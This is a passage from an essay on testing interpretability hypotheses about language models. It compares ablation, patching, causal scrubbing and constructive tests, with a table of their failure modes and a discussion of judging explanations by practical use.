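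The other 55% of the labels may still be right, because the removal test can also fail. The study checked the test on directions chosen for their expected effect on the concept. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labelled features. In the larger model, removing such directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't be used to validate the test. The test that added a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labelled features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

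### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests when researchers use them to support a hypothesis about what part of a model does.

| Test | What it supplies to the model | What a pass supports | How a false hypothesis can pass | How a true hypothesis can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zeros, an average or a value from an unrelated input | The behaviour needs the removed part, or needs only the parts that remain | The replacement causes the damage, or supplies the answer | Backup parts compensate, or later layers lack a steady signal they rely on |
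| Whole patching | Everything at one place in another run | Something that differs between the runs passes through that place | The copy contains something else that produces the effect | Both runs have the same value there, or other places still hold the old value |
| Partial patching | One variable from another run, with the rest unchanged | The chosen directions can control that variable | The patch opens a path the model doesn't use, or a flexible map does the work | The chosen directions don't isolate the variable, or the rest contradicts it |
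| Causal scrubbing | Activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | The differences that the hypothesis ignores don't affect the average result | Errors cancel, features always occur together, or the data allows no swaps | A mostly true hypothesis scores badly because small omissions add up |
| Constructive test | A vector calculated from the hypothesis | The formula contains enough for later layers to produce the behaviour | Later layers correct its errors, or the formula is flexible enough to fit anything | The vector lacks something unrelated that later layers need |

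The last column's entry for causal scrubbing describes a hypothesis that is mostly, but not completely, true. If the hypothesis were completely true, only chance could lower its score.

### Which tests complement each other

Removing a part and supplying it again are useful to test together because they can go wrong in different ways. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both in its search, scoring the same set of heads on removal and recovery, with patches in both directions. If supplying a part works but removing it has no effect, other parts may hold the same information, or the supplied vector may work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. To find out which, researchers can leave the part at its natural value and remove the others that might do the same job. The behaviour should continue if the part is redundant, but not if the vector worked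 through an unused path, since that path carries nothing on ordinary inputs.

A constructive test also needs a comparison with patching in the whole real activation at the same place. If the real activation works and the built one doesn't, the formula is missing something. If neither works, the model may be using information from somewhere else, so we can't conclude much about the formula from the failure.

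Causal scrubbing and constructive tests cover different parts of an explanation. Scrubbing can test a whole chain of components at once and reveal information that the hypothesis left out. Constructive tests use a formula that can describe the activations themselves and supply cases that the data lacks, although usually at only one or two places in the model. For a hypothesis like the Clock, a researcher could build the helices for the two numbers and their sum, and use scrubbing to test whether the connections between them carry anything else that matters.

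More tests don't help if they all miss the same thing. Kadu and colleagues show that the rival hypotheses remaining after two experiments are those neither experiment could detect. In the earlier example, where A outputs a and B normally outputs b = 2a, patching each component separately can't detect the term a(b − 2a) in the score. Holding B at its original output of 0 while patching A detects that term but not the term ab. Doing both experiments detects both terms but still misses ab(b − 2a). Setting a to 1 and b to 5 in the same run would reveal this term, which then equals 15.

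All five tests also depend on the choice of inputs. If two features always occur together in the data, every test may support an explanation based on the wrong one, so researchers need some inputs where one feature occurs without the other. They can also use the explanation to predict a new mistake by the network, which requires no change to the activations. Wang and colleagues did this by repeating the right name.

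### Judging explanations by their use

Because many explanations can fit the same evidence, some researchers would judge them by whether they are useful. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others recommend practical test tasks where success would be progress towards an ultimate goal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict or control a model. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe a system differently but predict the same results.

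An empty explanation is less likely to succeed at a practical task than to get a good reconstruction score, and a practical task gives researchers a reason to stop adding detail. Testing explanations this way also helps with the dispute over subspace patching. A direction that reliably changes a model's answers is useful for that purpose even if the model doesn't normally use it, but it could be useless for monitoring what the model is representing.

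Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail where it matters. For example, probes built on SAE features can fail when the data changes. Joshi and colleagues suggest asking how much a given use requires of an explanation. Steering a model may only require finding the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, whereas editing one piece of knowledge may require separating it from everything else.

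I find this objection convincing for safety, where the important cases are often ones that nobody has tested.

Two explanations of why a model refuses harmful requests could predict its answers to every known jailbreak equally well but make different predictions about the next one. Practical success can't show which explanation is better until someone finds that jailbreak, but an intervention for which they predict different results might show it sooner. The practical standard may be enough for editing or steering a model on familiar inputs, where failures are easy to see and correct.
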